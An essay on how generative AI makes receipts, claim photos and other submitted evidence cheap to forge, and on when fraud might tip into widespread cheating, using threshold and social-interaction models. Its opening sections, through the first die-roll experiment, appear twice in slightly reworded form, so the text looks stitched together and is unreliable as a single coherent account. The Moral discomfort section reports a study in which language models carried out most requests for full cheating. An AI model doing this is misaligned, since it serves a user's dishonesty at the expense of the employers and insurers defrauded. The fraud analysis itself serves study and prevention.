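# Tipping points in compliance when AI makes evidence cheap to forge

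## Submitted documents and the cost of forging them

Submitted evidence is a document, photograph or recording supplied by the person who gains if the decision-maker believes it. Banks accept images of cheques, insurers pay for car damage based on the owner's photographs, and employers repay expenses from pictures of receipts, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026). Benefit offices, courts and public buyers also depend on such evidence. Generative AI, software that produces images, text and recordings on request, has made much of it cheap to fake. The effect on compliance, the share of claimants who claim truthfully when they could cheat, is less clear. Cheap forgery could raise fraud gradually, or it could push an institution into a state where cheating leads to more cheating.

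An employee on a work trip might pay $40 for dinner and submit a photo of the receipt for reimbursement. Nobody in the accounts office saw the dinner. A clerk could call the restaurant or wait for third-party information, which means facts supplied by someone other than the claimant, such as a card statement from the bank. Because the claim is only $40, the clerk just looks at the photo and pays.

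The picture was worth looking at because an honest diner already had the receipt and a liar had to make one. A document screens out liars only if it costs them more than it costs honest people, and the difference has to be large enough to matter against the money at stake. Write G for the payment, h for the honest claimant's cost of producing the document, and c for the forging cost, which covers everything that deters a forger apart from punishment. Write p for the chance of getting caught and F for the penalty. The honest claimant bothers to claim when h < G. The liar gives up when

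c + pF > (1 − p)G

and the document does its job only while both conditions hold. Some invented figures show how this works. Let G be $40, let p be 5 percent, and let the employee regard the penalty as a $200 loss. The expected gain from lying is then $38 and the expected penalty $10, so the forging cost has to exceed $28. If a passable fake takes $25 worth of money, time and effort, a conscience worth a little over $3 keeps the employee honest. If it takes $1, the conscience has to be worth more than $27.

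Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions designed their workflows for a world in which certain proofs were "costly to fabricate and therefore informative". Four things deterred forgery: the money and time it took, the skill it required, moral discomfort, and fear of punishment. The first three make up c, and the last is the term pF. Generative AI has weakened some of these deterrents much more than others.

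### Money, time and skill

The money and time needed to forge a document have fallen more than the other costs of forgery. In November 2025 ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, warned that free tools let anyone fabricate convincing evidence of an expense in seconds. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts in March 2025, when the fakes it caught came from templates. AI accounted for about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents in September 2025, according to ICAEW, and for 70.8 percent of the fake receipts by mid-May 2026, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. Such a quick change suggests that AI tools are much cheaper or better than templates, but it doesn't show whether the same people switched or new people began forging receipts.

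Skill is harder to price. A fake has to pass whatever check the institution actually makes, so the best available measure is how often people spot fakes. In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers rated the realism of 1,235 receipts, 935 of them made with OpenAI's 2025 image software. If a score of three or less out of five counts as suspicion, the workers suspected 77 percent of the fakes and 12 percent of the genuine receipts. Many of the fakes also contained sums that did not add up, but the workers were asked to judge appearance and mostly had no reason to check the arithmetic. A language model that did check it caught 97 percent of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues expect these errors to become less common as the software improves.

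Fakes from newer image generators are harder to detect by eye. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes (car damage, spoiled food, receipts) and had six generators produce a counterpart to each. They then showed 20 pictures, half of them real, to each of 136 lay volunteers, who knew that some might be synthetic. The volunteers were right 64.8 percent of the time. They recognised 93 percent of the fakes from the weakest generator but 48.5 percent of those from the strongest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Even the latter result is slightly better than chance, because they called only 35.8 percent of genuine pictures fake. However, they mistook 51.3 percent of the real receipts for fakes. A clerk who acted on such judgements would make many wrongful refusals, in which an anti-fraud measure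 rejects or deters an honest claimant. In another test, which ChannelNews reported in *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, people identified documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 only 50.1 percent of the time.

Professional experience did not obviously help reviewers in a small trial, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed a package of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms in which AI agents had replaced the holder's identity. Nobody told them that the files were false. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6 percent) raised a concern that matched a real alteration, and all 14 relied on a mismatch, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. No remark about a document's appearance identified an edit, and the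 reviewers identified no edits in the 31 files without a mismatch. Three reviewers are too few to represent the profession, the trial included no genuine files for comparison, and its lead author, like that of the receipt study, works at Scam.ai, a detection company. Still, the result fits the others in that only inconsistencies remained detectable, and avoiding those takes a forger care more than skill.

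Forging a document still takes skill when someone checks more than its appearance. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models can imitate the look of identity documents but fail to reproduce the structural and forensic features that a specialist tests, and concluded that the risk of such forgery may be overestimated. A restaurant receipt has few such features for a forger to reproduce.

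### Moral discomfort

Most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and having software cheat for them might ease that discomfort. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the first of their main studies, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group specified the number to report for each possible roll. Another chose among three sets of example reports, from honest to fully dishonest, for the program to learn from. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

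Of those who reported for themselves, 95 percent were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 percent with explicit rules, about 50 percent with example data and about 15 percent with the dial. The figures were nearly the same among those who delegated in a follow-up with 801 people, who could choose whether to do so. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so a participant who left it near the middle out of indifference counted as a partial cheat. The main pattern held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the drop to 15 percent.

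## Submitted documents and the cost of forging them

Submitted evidence is a document, photograph or recording supplied by the person who gains if the decision-maker believes it. Banks accept images of cheques, insurers pay for car damage based on the owner's photographs, and employers repay expenses from pictures of receipts, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026). Benefit offices, courts and public buyers also depend on such evidence. Generative AI, software that produces images, text and recordings, has made much of it cheap to fake. The effect on compliance, the share of claimants who claim truthfully when they could cheat, is less clear. Cheap forgery could raise fraud gradually, or it could push an institution into a state where cheating leads to more cheating.

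Suppose an employee pays $40 for dinner on a work trip, photographs the receipt and asks to be reimbursed. Nobody in the accounts office saw the dinner, but a clerk could verify it by calling the restaurant or waiting for third-party information (facts from someone other than the claimant, such as a card statement sent by the bank). Because the claim is only $40, the clerk just looks at the photo and pays.

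The picture was worth looking at because an honest diner already had the receipt and a liar had to make one. A document screens out liars only if it costs them more than it costs honest people, and the difference has to be large enough to matter against the money at stake. Write G for the payment, h for the honest claimant's cost of producing the document, and c for the forging cost, which covers everything that deters a forger apart from punishment. Write p for the chance of getting caught and F for the penalty. The honest claimant bothers to claim when h < G. The liar gives up when

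c + pF > (1 − p)G

and the document does its job only while both conditions hold. Some invented figures show how this works. Let G be $40, let p be 5 percent, and let the employee regard the penalty as a $200 loss. The expected gain from lying is then $38 and the expected penalty $10, so the forging cost has to exceed $28. If a passable fake takes $25 worth of money, time and effort, a conscience worth a little over $3 keeps the employee honest. If it takes $1, the conscience has to be worth more than $27.

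Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that many institutions designed their workflows for a world in which certain proofs were "costly to fabricate and therefore informative". Four things deterred forgers: the money and time required, the skill required, moral discomfort, and fear of punishment. The first three make up c, and the last is the term pF. Generative AI has weakened some of these deterrents much more than others.

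### Money, time and skill

Of the things a forger needs, money and time have fallen the most. ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants, warned in November that free tools let anyone fabricate convincing evidence of an expense in seconds. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts in March 2025, when the fakes it caught came from templates. AI accounted for about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents in September 2025 (ICAEW 2025) and 70.8 percent of the fake receipts by mid-May 2026 (Treasury News Network, *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*). Such a fast change suggests that AI tools are much cheaper or better than templates, but the figures don't show whether the same people switched or new people started forging.

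The skill needed to forge a document is harder to measure. A forger needs a fake that passes whatever check the institution actually makes, so the best available measure is how often people spot fakes. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowd workers rate the realism of 1,235 receipts, 935 of them made with OpenAI's 2025 image software. If a score of three or less out of five counts as suspicion, the workers suspected 77 percent of the fakes and 12 percent of the genuine receipts. Most of the fakes also contained arithmetic errors, but the workers were judging appearance and had no reason to check the sums. The best language model that did check them caught 97 percent of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues expect these errors to become rarer as the image software improves.

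Newer generators already produce better fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes (car damage, spoiled food, receipts) and had six generators produce a counterpart to each. Each of 136 lay volunteers then judged 20 pictures, half of them real, knowing that some might be synthetic. The volunteers were right 64.8 percent of the time. They recognised 93 percent of the fakes from the weakest generator but only 48.5 percent of those from the strongest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Even with the strongest generator, they did slightly better than guessing, because they called only 35.8 percent of genuine pictures fake.

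The volunteers made the opposite error with receipts, judging 51.3 percent of the real ones to be fake. A clerk who acted on such judgements would cause many wrongful refusals, in which an anti-fraud measure rejects or deters an honest claimant. ChannelNews's *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes another test, in which people identified documents altered with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 only 50.1 percent of the time.

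Professional experience did not obviously help in a small trial described in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed a package of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms in which AI agents had replaced the holder's identity. Nobody told them that the files were false. Of their 132 judgements, 14 (10.6 percent) raised a concern traceable to a real alteration, and all 14 were based on a mismatch, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. None of their remarks about a document's appearance identified an edit, and they found no alterations in the 31 files without a mismatch. Three reviewers are too few to represent the profession, and the trial included no genuine files for comparison. Simiao Ren, who led the trial and co-led the receipt study, is also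 affiliated with Scam.ai, a company in the detection business.

Forging a document still takes skill where someone checks more than its appearance. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models imitate the surface of identity papers but fail to reproduce their structural and forensic features, and concluded that the risk of forgeries good enough to pass a forensic check may be overestimated. That conclusion may not apply to restaurant receipts, which have few such features.

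### Moral discomfort

Most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, but they might mind less if software does the cheating for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first of their main studies, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for each roll reported as a one, rising to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. One group specified the number to report for each possible roll. Another chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to fully dishonest, for the program to learn from. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

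Of those who reported for themselves, 95 percent were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 percent with explicit rules, about 50 percent with example data and about 15 percent with the dial. A follow-up with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures among those who did. The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so a participant who left it near the middle out of indifference counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, but the order of the groups is more certain than the size of the drop to 15 percent.

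Asking a chatbot for a false receipt is more like making a plain request than turning a dial, and plain requests had a much weaker effect on the person asking. About a quarter of the 390 people who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for it more often than human agents. In a tax version of the experiment, people told machines to declare slightly less income than they told humans to, 82.9 percent against 85.0 percent.

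Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned more if they followed instructions. Four language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's request reduced the models' cheating most. With general reminders about honesty, three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll task.

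How readily AI carries out requests probably matters more for forgery than any reduction in the user's guilt. People who couldn't make a false invoice themselves used to need a helper, who could refuse or tell someone. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues are a limited guide to fraud, because the die-roll stakes were at most 60 cents and newer models have since replaced all four that they tested.

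### Fear of punishment

The penalties have hardly changed. Many American property policies become void if the insured intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and Debevoise points out that state laws often make knowingly false statements to an insurer a crime. But in practice, when the proof of fraud is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim and refuse only the inflated part. A claimant caught exaggerating a real loss may then still receive everything the insurer owed, which puts F close to zero.

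AI can make forgers harder to catch by producing convincing fakes, but it can also leave traces that expose them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI marks every image from its GPT-4o model as AI-made in the file's metadata, which is stored with the picture but not visible in it. Checkers need the right software to see the mark, and a knowledgeable user may be able to remove it. Köbis and colleagues also raise the possibility that delegating a lie to a machine leaves more evidence than delegating it to a person.

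### Who uses the tools

Cheaper forgery could reach institutions through professional forgers or through claimants who would never otherwise have tried it. The most detailed evidence on the professionals comes from *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network, covering February 2018 to January 2026. The paper groups the communities by six stages of a fraud, from hacking skills through forged identity papers to laundering the proceeds, and searches the text for 32 AI-related terms, such as ChatGPT and deepfake.

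Only 1,102 items matched, or 0.30 percent of the total. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but 62 percent of the matches came from a single hacking community. In the two communities devoted to false identity papers, the share was 0.18 percent, or 30 items in eight years. Sundriyal and colleagues had already found that 8.8 percent of accounts wrote 48.4 percent of the content, mostly in the communities where members exchange knowledge, and concluded that AI entered "along this same channel rather than redrawing it".

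Word counts measure how often forum users discuss a tool, and forgers may use one without discussing it. Sundriyal and colleagues say that one semi-public forum cannot show whether the small numbers reflect a real ceiling or only a delay. The study also leaves out amateurs, such as an employee with a phone and a free image tool, who has no reason to visit Dread. Professional forgers already had the skill, so making it easier to acquire changes little for them, but it removes the main practical obstacle for the employee. If AI changes the amount of fraud in claims like the $40 dinner, it will more likely do so through people who don't use criminal forums.

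### Invented, inflated and embellished claims

Forged evidence can support three kinds of claim. An invented claim is for an expense that never happened. An inflated claim raises the amount of a real expense, for example from $40 to $90. In a true claim with embellished proof, only the evidence is false, as when an employee really spent $40, lost the receipt and had software make another. A survey by Atomik Research in the United States and Britain, which PYMNTS describes in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, found all three among employees who had turned to AI: 19 percent had fabricated a purchase, 15 percent had inflated a real expense and 6 percent had recreated a lost receipt. These figures are self-reported, and a vendor published them.

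Embellishing a true claim probably weighs least on the conscience, because the claimant takes only what the employer owes. Someone who inflates a claim can still point to a real event. Tools that alter genuine photographs are useful for both, and insurers in Britain have surveyed how willing people are to edit a photograph. Forged images and fraud therefore do not always occur together. Software that detects AI images will flag a forged replacement for a lost receipt, although the money is due, and will pass a genuine photograph of somebody else's dented car.

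### Detected fraud and prevalence

Detected fraud depends on how hard and how well an institution looks, while prevalence is the true share of claims that are fraudulent. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that 2 percent of claims are false and an office catches one in ten of them, so detected fraud is 0.2 percent of claims. Better fakes then cut its catch to one in twenty while false claims rise to 3 percent. Detected fraud falls to 0.15 percent, so fraud appears to have declined when it has risen. A new detector can have the opposite effect, raising detected fraud while prevalence falls.

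AppZen's 70.8 percent is a share of the fake receipts it caught, so it indicates what forgers use but gives very little information about how common fakes are. The company's co-founder told Treasury News Network that fakes remain an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

The number of suspected forgeries doesn't show how common forgery is either. If reviewers as accurate as the volunteers in the experiment by Tan and colleagues checked 100 pictures, two of them fake, they would flag about 36, of which one or two would be fake. Prevalence can only be estimated by checking randomly chosen claims, with an investigator establishing the facts of each one, preferably from third-party information. These checks cost money and inconvenience honest claimants, which helps explain why figures for detected fraud are much easier to find.

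In the inequality above, any fall in c tempts the claimants for whom honesty was only just the better choice. As long as p and F stay fixed, we would therefore expect some rise in fraud, and its size depends on how many people are near that margin. For fraud to jump from a low stable level to a high one, a claimant's forging cost or risk of getting caught would have to depend on how many others are cheating, which the inequality leaves out. A small further fall in c could then carry an institution past the tipping point between the two levels.

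## How cheating by some can lead others to cheat

A claimant who forges whenever (1 − p)G exceeds c + pF decides without considering what others do. Economists owe this model of the offender largely to Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else and differ only in their benefits and costs. The number of offences a person commits then depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment and a variable covering everything else, such as what the person could earn legally.

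More certain conviction and harsher punishment both reduce offences, but not equally. If an insurer doubles the chance of catching a forger and halves the penalty, the expected penalty stays the same but the outcome becomes less variable. This deters people who like risk and encourages people who dislike it. Early studies of American felonies found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, and Becker inferred that offenders like risk, at least at the punishments they then faced.

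Becker calculated the total number of offences by adding up individual decisions, each made without regard to what other people do. Fraud can still change a great deal under this assumption. In the example of the $40 dinner, an employee forges if the forging cost is below $28. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees have forging costs between $29 and $31. If their costs fall by $4, all 60 will forge, but they will stop if costs return to the old level. A jump in fraud is therefore not enough to show that cheats influence one another. If they did, the 60 might carry on forging after costs went back up.

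### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled how a person's decision depends on how many others have made the same choice. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to join. He adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used thresholds to study when residents leave a neighbourhood as its racial mix changes. Granovetter's main illustration was a riot, in which each rioter's risk of arrest falls as more people join.

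In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot spreads until all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody follows the instigator. Because this small change reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one, Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd does.

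A small change in one person's willingness to cheat can lead a whole office to cheat. Suppose each of 100 employees will forge receipts once a certain number of colleagues do. This threshold is 0 for one employee, 2 for two others, and 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 99 for the rest. Only the first employee forges, because nobody else will join after seeing just one forger. If a new image tool makes forging a little easier for one of the two employees with a threshold of 2, and lowers that threshold to 1, that employee starts forging too. There are then two forgers, which is enough for the other employee with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow one by one until everyone forges. The average threshold has fallen by only 0.01.

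For larger groups, Granovetter let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below r. If a share r takes part now, a share F(r) takes part in the next period, and the process stops where F(r) = r. Schelling analysed smooth distributions of preferences and found that there may be several such points, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*. When two or more are stable under the same costs and penalties, there are multiple equilibria.

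A forged receipt is harder to notice than a riot, because it looks like any other receipt and the forger has every reason to keep quiet about it. Other employees can react only to what they hear, what they suspect and what happens to the people they know. This limits the spread of cheating and makes it important how one employee's cheating influences others, which can happen in at least three ways.

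### Learning the method

A colleague who forges can show others how. Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2003), in *Social Networks and Crime Decisions*, modelled this by assuming that criminals learn from their criminal friends, so the more effort those friends put into crime, the lower a criminal's chance of getting caught. Each person first chooses between crime and a job with a fixed wage, and those who choose crime then decide how much effort to put into it. All criminals, friends or not, also compete for the same loot.

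Competition lowers what each criminal earns, even when the criminals know each other. Suppose the expected punishment is half of the maximum the model allows (φ = 0.5). One criminal working alone then earns 0.0625 in the model's units, while two who know each other earn 0.04 each and two strangers earn 0.028 each. If the wage is 0.05, exactly one of two friends does better by committing crime than by working. It could be either of them, even though they are identical. Calvó-Armengol and Zenou found that whole networks can likewise settle at several different levels of crime.

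People who forge expense claims compete with each other much less, because an employer's payment on one false receipt doesn't reduce its payment on the next. With little competition, the main influence left is the help people get from friends, so one person's cheating makes cheating more attractive to the rest. Researchers have looked for this kind of spread among colleagues filing tax returns in Austria and Denmark, and among online friends in American pandemic-loan fraud.

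Generative AI may weaken this channel, since a free tool can stand in for a skilled friend. But a colleague who has already been paid can still pass on local knowledge that the tool lacks, such as which claims the accounts office pays without phoning to check.

### Weaker norms

Part of what deters people from forging evidence is moral discomfort, which may weaken as more people forge. *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Assar Lindbeck, Sten Nyberg and Jörgen Weibull, 1999) models a similar effect. People choose between working and living on benefits, and those on benefits feel less embarrassed the more recipients there are. The same benefit level can therefore lead to few recipients, who feel the norm strongly, or many, who hardly feel it. Recipients in the model do nothing dishonest, but the mechanism applies easily to cheating.

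*Crime and Social Interactions* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 1996) describes a similar effect for crime. As criminals multiply, the average criminal becomes a normal member of society and the stigma fades. In the notation of the dinner example, c falls as the share of forgers rises.

The effect depends on the share of people believed to be cheating, which may be far from the true share. An employee who reads that many others submit AI-made receipts may feel less guilty about doing so, even if the evidence is a vendor's survey or a count of only the fakes that a detector caught. Publicity about fraud could therefore lower c, although it might also make readers expect a higher risk.

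### Enforcement congestion

Cheats can also lower one another's risk of getting caught, even if they never meet. Becker measured the work of police and courts by the number of offences they clear, which is the chance of conviction times the number of offences. Keeping that chance constant as offences rise costs more money, so without more money the chance must fall. Enforcement congestion is this fall in each cheat's risk when the number of cheats grows but the number of investigators doesn't.

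Suppose an office can carry out 300 investigations a year, and each one catches a forgery as long as any remain. If there are 200 forgeries, the office catches them all. If there are 1,000, it catches 300, or 30 percent. If there are 6,000, the risk of being caught falls to 5 percent.

For the $40 claim with a $200 penalty, forging pays if 40 − 240p is greater than c, where p is the chance of being caught and c is the cost of forging. If forging costs $25, p must be below 6.25 percent, which requires 4,800 others to be forging too. If it costs $1, p must be below 16.25 percent, which requires only about 1,850 others. If the office receives 10,000 claims from people who are all alike, there are two equilibria. In one, nobody forges, because a lone forger would certainly be caught. In the other, everybody forges, because the risk of being caught is 3 percent. Both equilibria remain when forgery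 gets cheaper, but fewer forgers are needed to move the office from the first to the second.

The example assumes that investigators always pick the right files. If the office chose 300 of the 10,000 claims at random, a forger would face a 3 percent chance of being checked whether there were 200 forgeries or 5,000. Random checks avoid congestion, but they deter very little at this scale. Targeted checks deter much more while forgeries are few, but they deter less as forgeries multiply. Fakes good enough to defeat the targeting also weaken deterrence, because the office then has to choose files almost at random.

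Claimants don't know p, so they have to guess it. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1991) models how people perceive the chance of punishment, instead of treating it as a fixed number that everyone shares. In Sah's account, people learn mostly from their own experience and from acquaintances. Someone whose friends cheat and get away with it concludes that the risk is low, and groups in similar circumstances can differ in how much crime they commit. Glaeser and colleagues describe the outcome as two possible equilibria, one with a lot of crime and few arrests per crime, and one with little crime and a high risk of arrest.

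Glaeser and colleagues found little support for the congestion channel in their own data. Across American cities in 1985, the correlation between crime rates and arrests per crime was −0.08, which explains less than 1 percent of the variation in crime, and across New York precincts there was no correlation. They suggest that police may concentrate on places with more crime, which would hide congestion. A claims office that can't borrow investigators from elsewhere can't respond this way, so the finding for police may not carry over.

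### A worked model

All three channels make forging more attractive as more people forge, and one equation can represent them together. Let x be the share of claimants who forge. Each claimant forges if a + kx plus a personal difference is above zero, where a is the private advantage of forging and k is the strength of other people's influence. If the personal differences follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one, then

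x = L(a + kx), where L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

William Brock and Steven Durlauf analysed this type of model in general form in 2001 as a discrete choice model, in which people choose between separate options such as forging or not forging. The share x appears on both sides because it results from the claimants' decisions and also influences them.

The dinner example shows what a and k mean in dollars. An employee there gains by forging if it costs less than $28. Suppose the cost of forging averages $68 across employees, with a scale parameter of $10 (a standard deviation of about $18). Then a = (28 − 68)/10 = −4. Raising a to −2.5 means cutting the average cost by $15, to $53. If k is 6, forging feels $60 cheaper to an employee who believes everyone forges than to one who believes nobody does.

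The table gives the percentage who forge for several values of a. The last two columns both have k = 6 and differ only in where the office starts.

| a | Average forging cost | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 6, a rising from −4 | k = 6, a falling from −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | $68 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −3.5 | $63 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| −3.2 | $60 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 90 |
| −3.0 | $58 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 93 |
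| −2.6 | $54 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 18 | 96 |
| −2.5 | $53 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 96 | 96 |

If people don't influence each other, the $15 fall in forging cost gradually raises the share of forgers from 1.8 to 7.6 percent. With k = 2, the share rises from 1.9 to 8.9 percent. The social multiplier, which is the total change in cheating divided by the change there would be without influence, is then about 1.2. With k = 6, the share rises from 2 to 96 percent, and the multiplier is about 16. Nearly all of that rise in the share comes in the last dollar of the fall in cost.

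A jump needs k above 4 because of the shape of L. Suppose 100 more people forge for some outside reason. Their example brings in about 100 × kx(1 − x) others in the next round, who bring in more in the round after that. The product x(1 − x) is largest when half the claimants forge, where it equals 1/4. So if k is below 4, every 100 extra forgers recruit fewer than 100 others at any level of cheating, the additions shrink from round to round, and the process settles at a single level. If k is above 4, there is a middle range in which 100 extra forgers recruit more than 100 others. With k = 6, that range runs from 21 to 79 percent. The tipping point on the way up is where the low equilibrium reaches the bottom of this range and disappears, which happens at a = −2.58, or an average forging cost of about $54.

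Even so, the share takes months to get there. If a rises to −2.5 at once and claimants respond each month to the previous month's share, forging climbs from 2 percent to 8 percent of claimants in the first month, then more slowly to a quarter after ten months. It passes half in month sixteen and 95 percent in month twenty. For most of the first year, the office would see steady growth that could also come from ordinary adoption of a new tool.

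Once forgery has spread, it is harder to reverse. Suppose the employer makes forgery more difficult and restores the average forging cost from $53 to $60, which puts a at −3.2. Before the office tipped, 5 percent forged at that cost, but now 90 percent still do, because each of them is surrounded by other forgers. This is an example of hysteresis, in which cheating stays high even after the costs that once kept it low are partly restored. At a = −3.2, an office that starts with less than about 60 percent forging settles at 5 percent, and one that starts above that share settles at 90. To bring forgery back down through cost alone, the employer would have to raise the average forging cost above $62, about $8 more than the cost at which the office tipped. Alternatively, a campaign that temporarily got the share below 60 percent would let the office return to 5 percent at a forging cost of $60.

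Whether k exceeds 4 depends on how strongly people influence each other relative to how much they differ. In the dinner example, k exceeds 4 only if going from nobody forging to everybody forging makes forging feel more than $40 cheaper, which is the full value of the claim. If employees were more alike, with a scale of $3 instead of $10, the drop would only have to exceed $12. Tipping is therefore more plausible in a uniform group with strong shared norms than among the varied customers of a large insurer.

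Enforcement congestion alone could not raise the share of employees forging dinner receipts to 96 percent. The chance of getting caught is already only 5 percent, and even if it fell to zero, the expected gain from forging would rise by just $12, or 1.2 units of a. Congestion could therefore multiply the odds of forging by at most 3.3, which would raise the share of employees who forge from 7.6 to 21 percent, for example. It can have a larger effect where an institution starts out catching most of its cheats. The linear term kx is also a simplification, because congestion has no effect until investigators run out of time and then grows quickly, while a norm might hold until cheating becomes common knowledge.

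### Crime across American cities

The best-known evidence that people influence one another's crimes comes from Glaeser and colleagues, who inferred this influence from how much crime rates differ between places. Atlantic City had 0.384 serious crimes per resident, while nearby Ridgewood Village had 0.008, though the Atlantic City figure includes crimes against tourists and leaves tourists out of the population count. Differences in local conditions generally explained less than 30 percent of the variation between cities or between New York precincts.

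Glaeser and colleagues model a city's residents as a circle in which each person watches the one before them. Some people always commit crimes and some never do, whatever the person before them does. Everyone else copies that person. Glaeser and colleagues call the first two groups fixed agents and write π for their combined share of the population. A fixed agent who steals starts a run of thieves that continues through the copiers until the next fixed agent. If that agent is law-abiding, the copiers after them are honest.

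If N people decided independently, each with a probability q of committing a crime, the city's crime rate would have a variance of q(1 − q)/N. Copying increases it. Two people who stand i places apart behave identically if no fixed agent has interrupted the chain between them, and the probability of that is (1 − π)^i. Otherwise their decisions are independent. Adding up these links over all distances, in both directions, multiplies the variance by

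f(π) = 1 + 2(1 − π)/π = (2 − π)/π.

When everyone is fixed, π and f are both 1, and the variance is the same as for independent decisions. When a tenth of the population is fixed, f is 19. In a city of 10,000 people with a crime rate of 5 percent, the typical deviation from the average would then be 0.95 percentage points instead of 0.22. The average distance between fixed agents, 1/π, is the size of the group that moves together.

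Glaeser and colleagues then used the observed variance to estimate f. For serious crimes in 658 cities in 1985, the variance was about 1,314 times what independent decisions in identical cities would produce. Much of that could reflect real differences between cities, so they removed the part that education, poverty, unemployment, policing, the share of households headed by women and other characteristics could explain. They used city size to account for differences they couldn't observe, because after weighting by population, the variance due to such differences grows with city size, while the variance due to copying does not. After these adjustments, f was about 755 and the group size was 377. When they also used the previous year's crime rate to predict 1986, f fell to 155, or to 73 with a larger allowance for what they couldn't observe.

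The estimates differ greatly by type of crime. The last column of the table adjusts for people who commit several crimes a year, since ten thefts by one thief look the same in the data as ten thefts by people copying one another.

| Crime, 1985 | f(π) | Group size | f(π) after allowing for repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larceny | 441 | 221 | 39 |
| Car theft | 382 | 191 | 136 |
| Burglary | 236 | 118 | 43 |
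| Assault | 224 | 112 | 132 |
| Robbery | 155 | 78 | 49 |
| Rape | 15 | 7 | not given |
| Murder | 4.5 | 2 | not given |

Glaeser and colleagues concluded that criminals' influence on one another is strongest for petty crimes, moderate for more serious ones and almost negligible for murder and rape. The contrast with murder looks solid, but the ranking of the other crimes does not, because larceny falls from the top of the list to just below burglary after allowing for repeat offenders. Larceny is the closest of these crimes to a small false claim, and a fraudster who submits ten invented receipts would likewise make influence look stronger than it is.

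As a check, Glaeser and colleagues applied the method to causes of death. The low scores for suicide (1.0) and diabetes (5.5) are reassuring, but heart disease scored 29.6. People rarely get heart disease because their neighbours have it, so some unmeasured difference between cities, perhaps in who moves where, probably explains the score. The estimate is imprecise, but it is not far below the adjusted figure for larceny. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that readers who doubt their assumptions should treat the index as reflecting both influence and unobserved differences.

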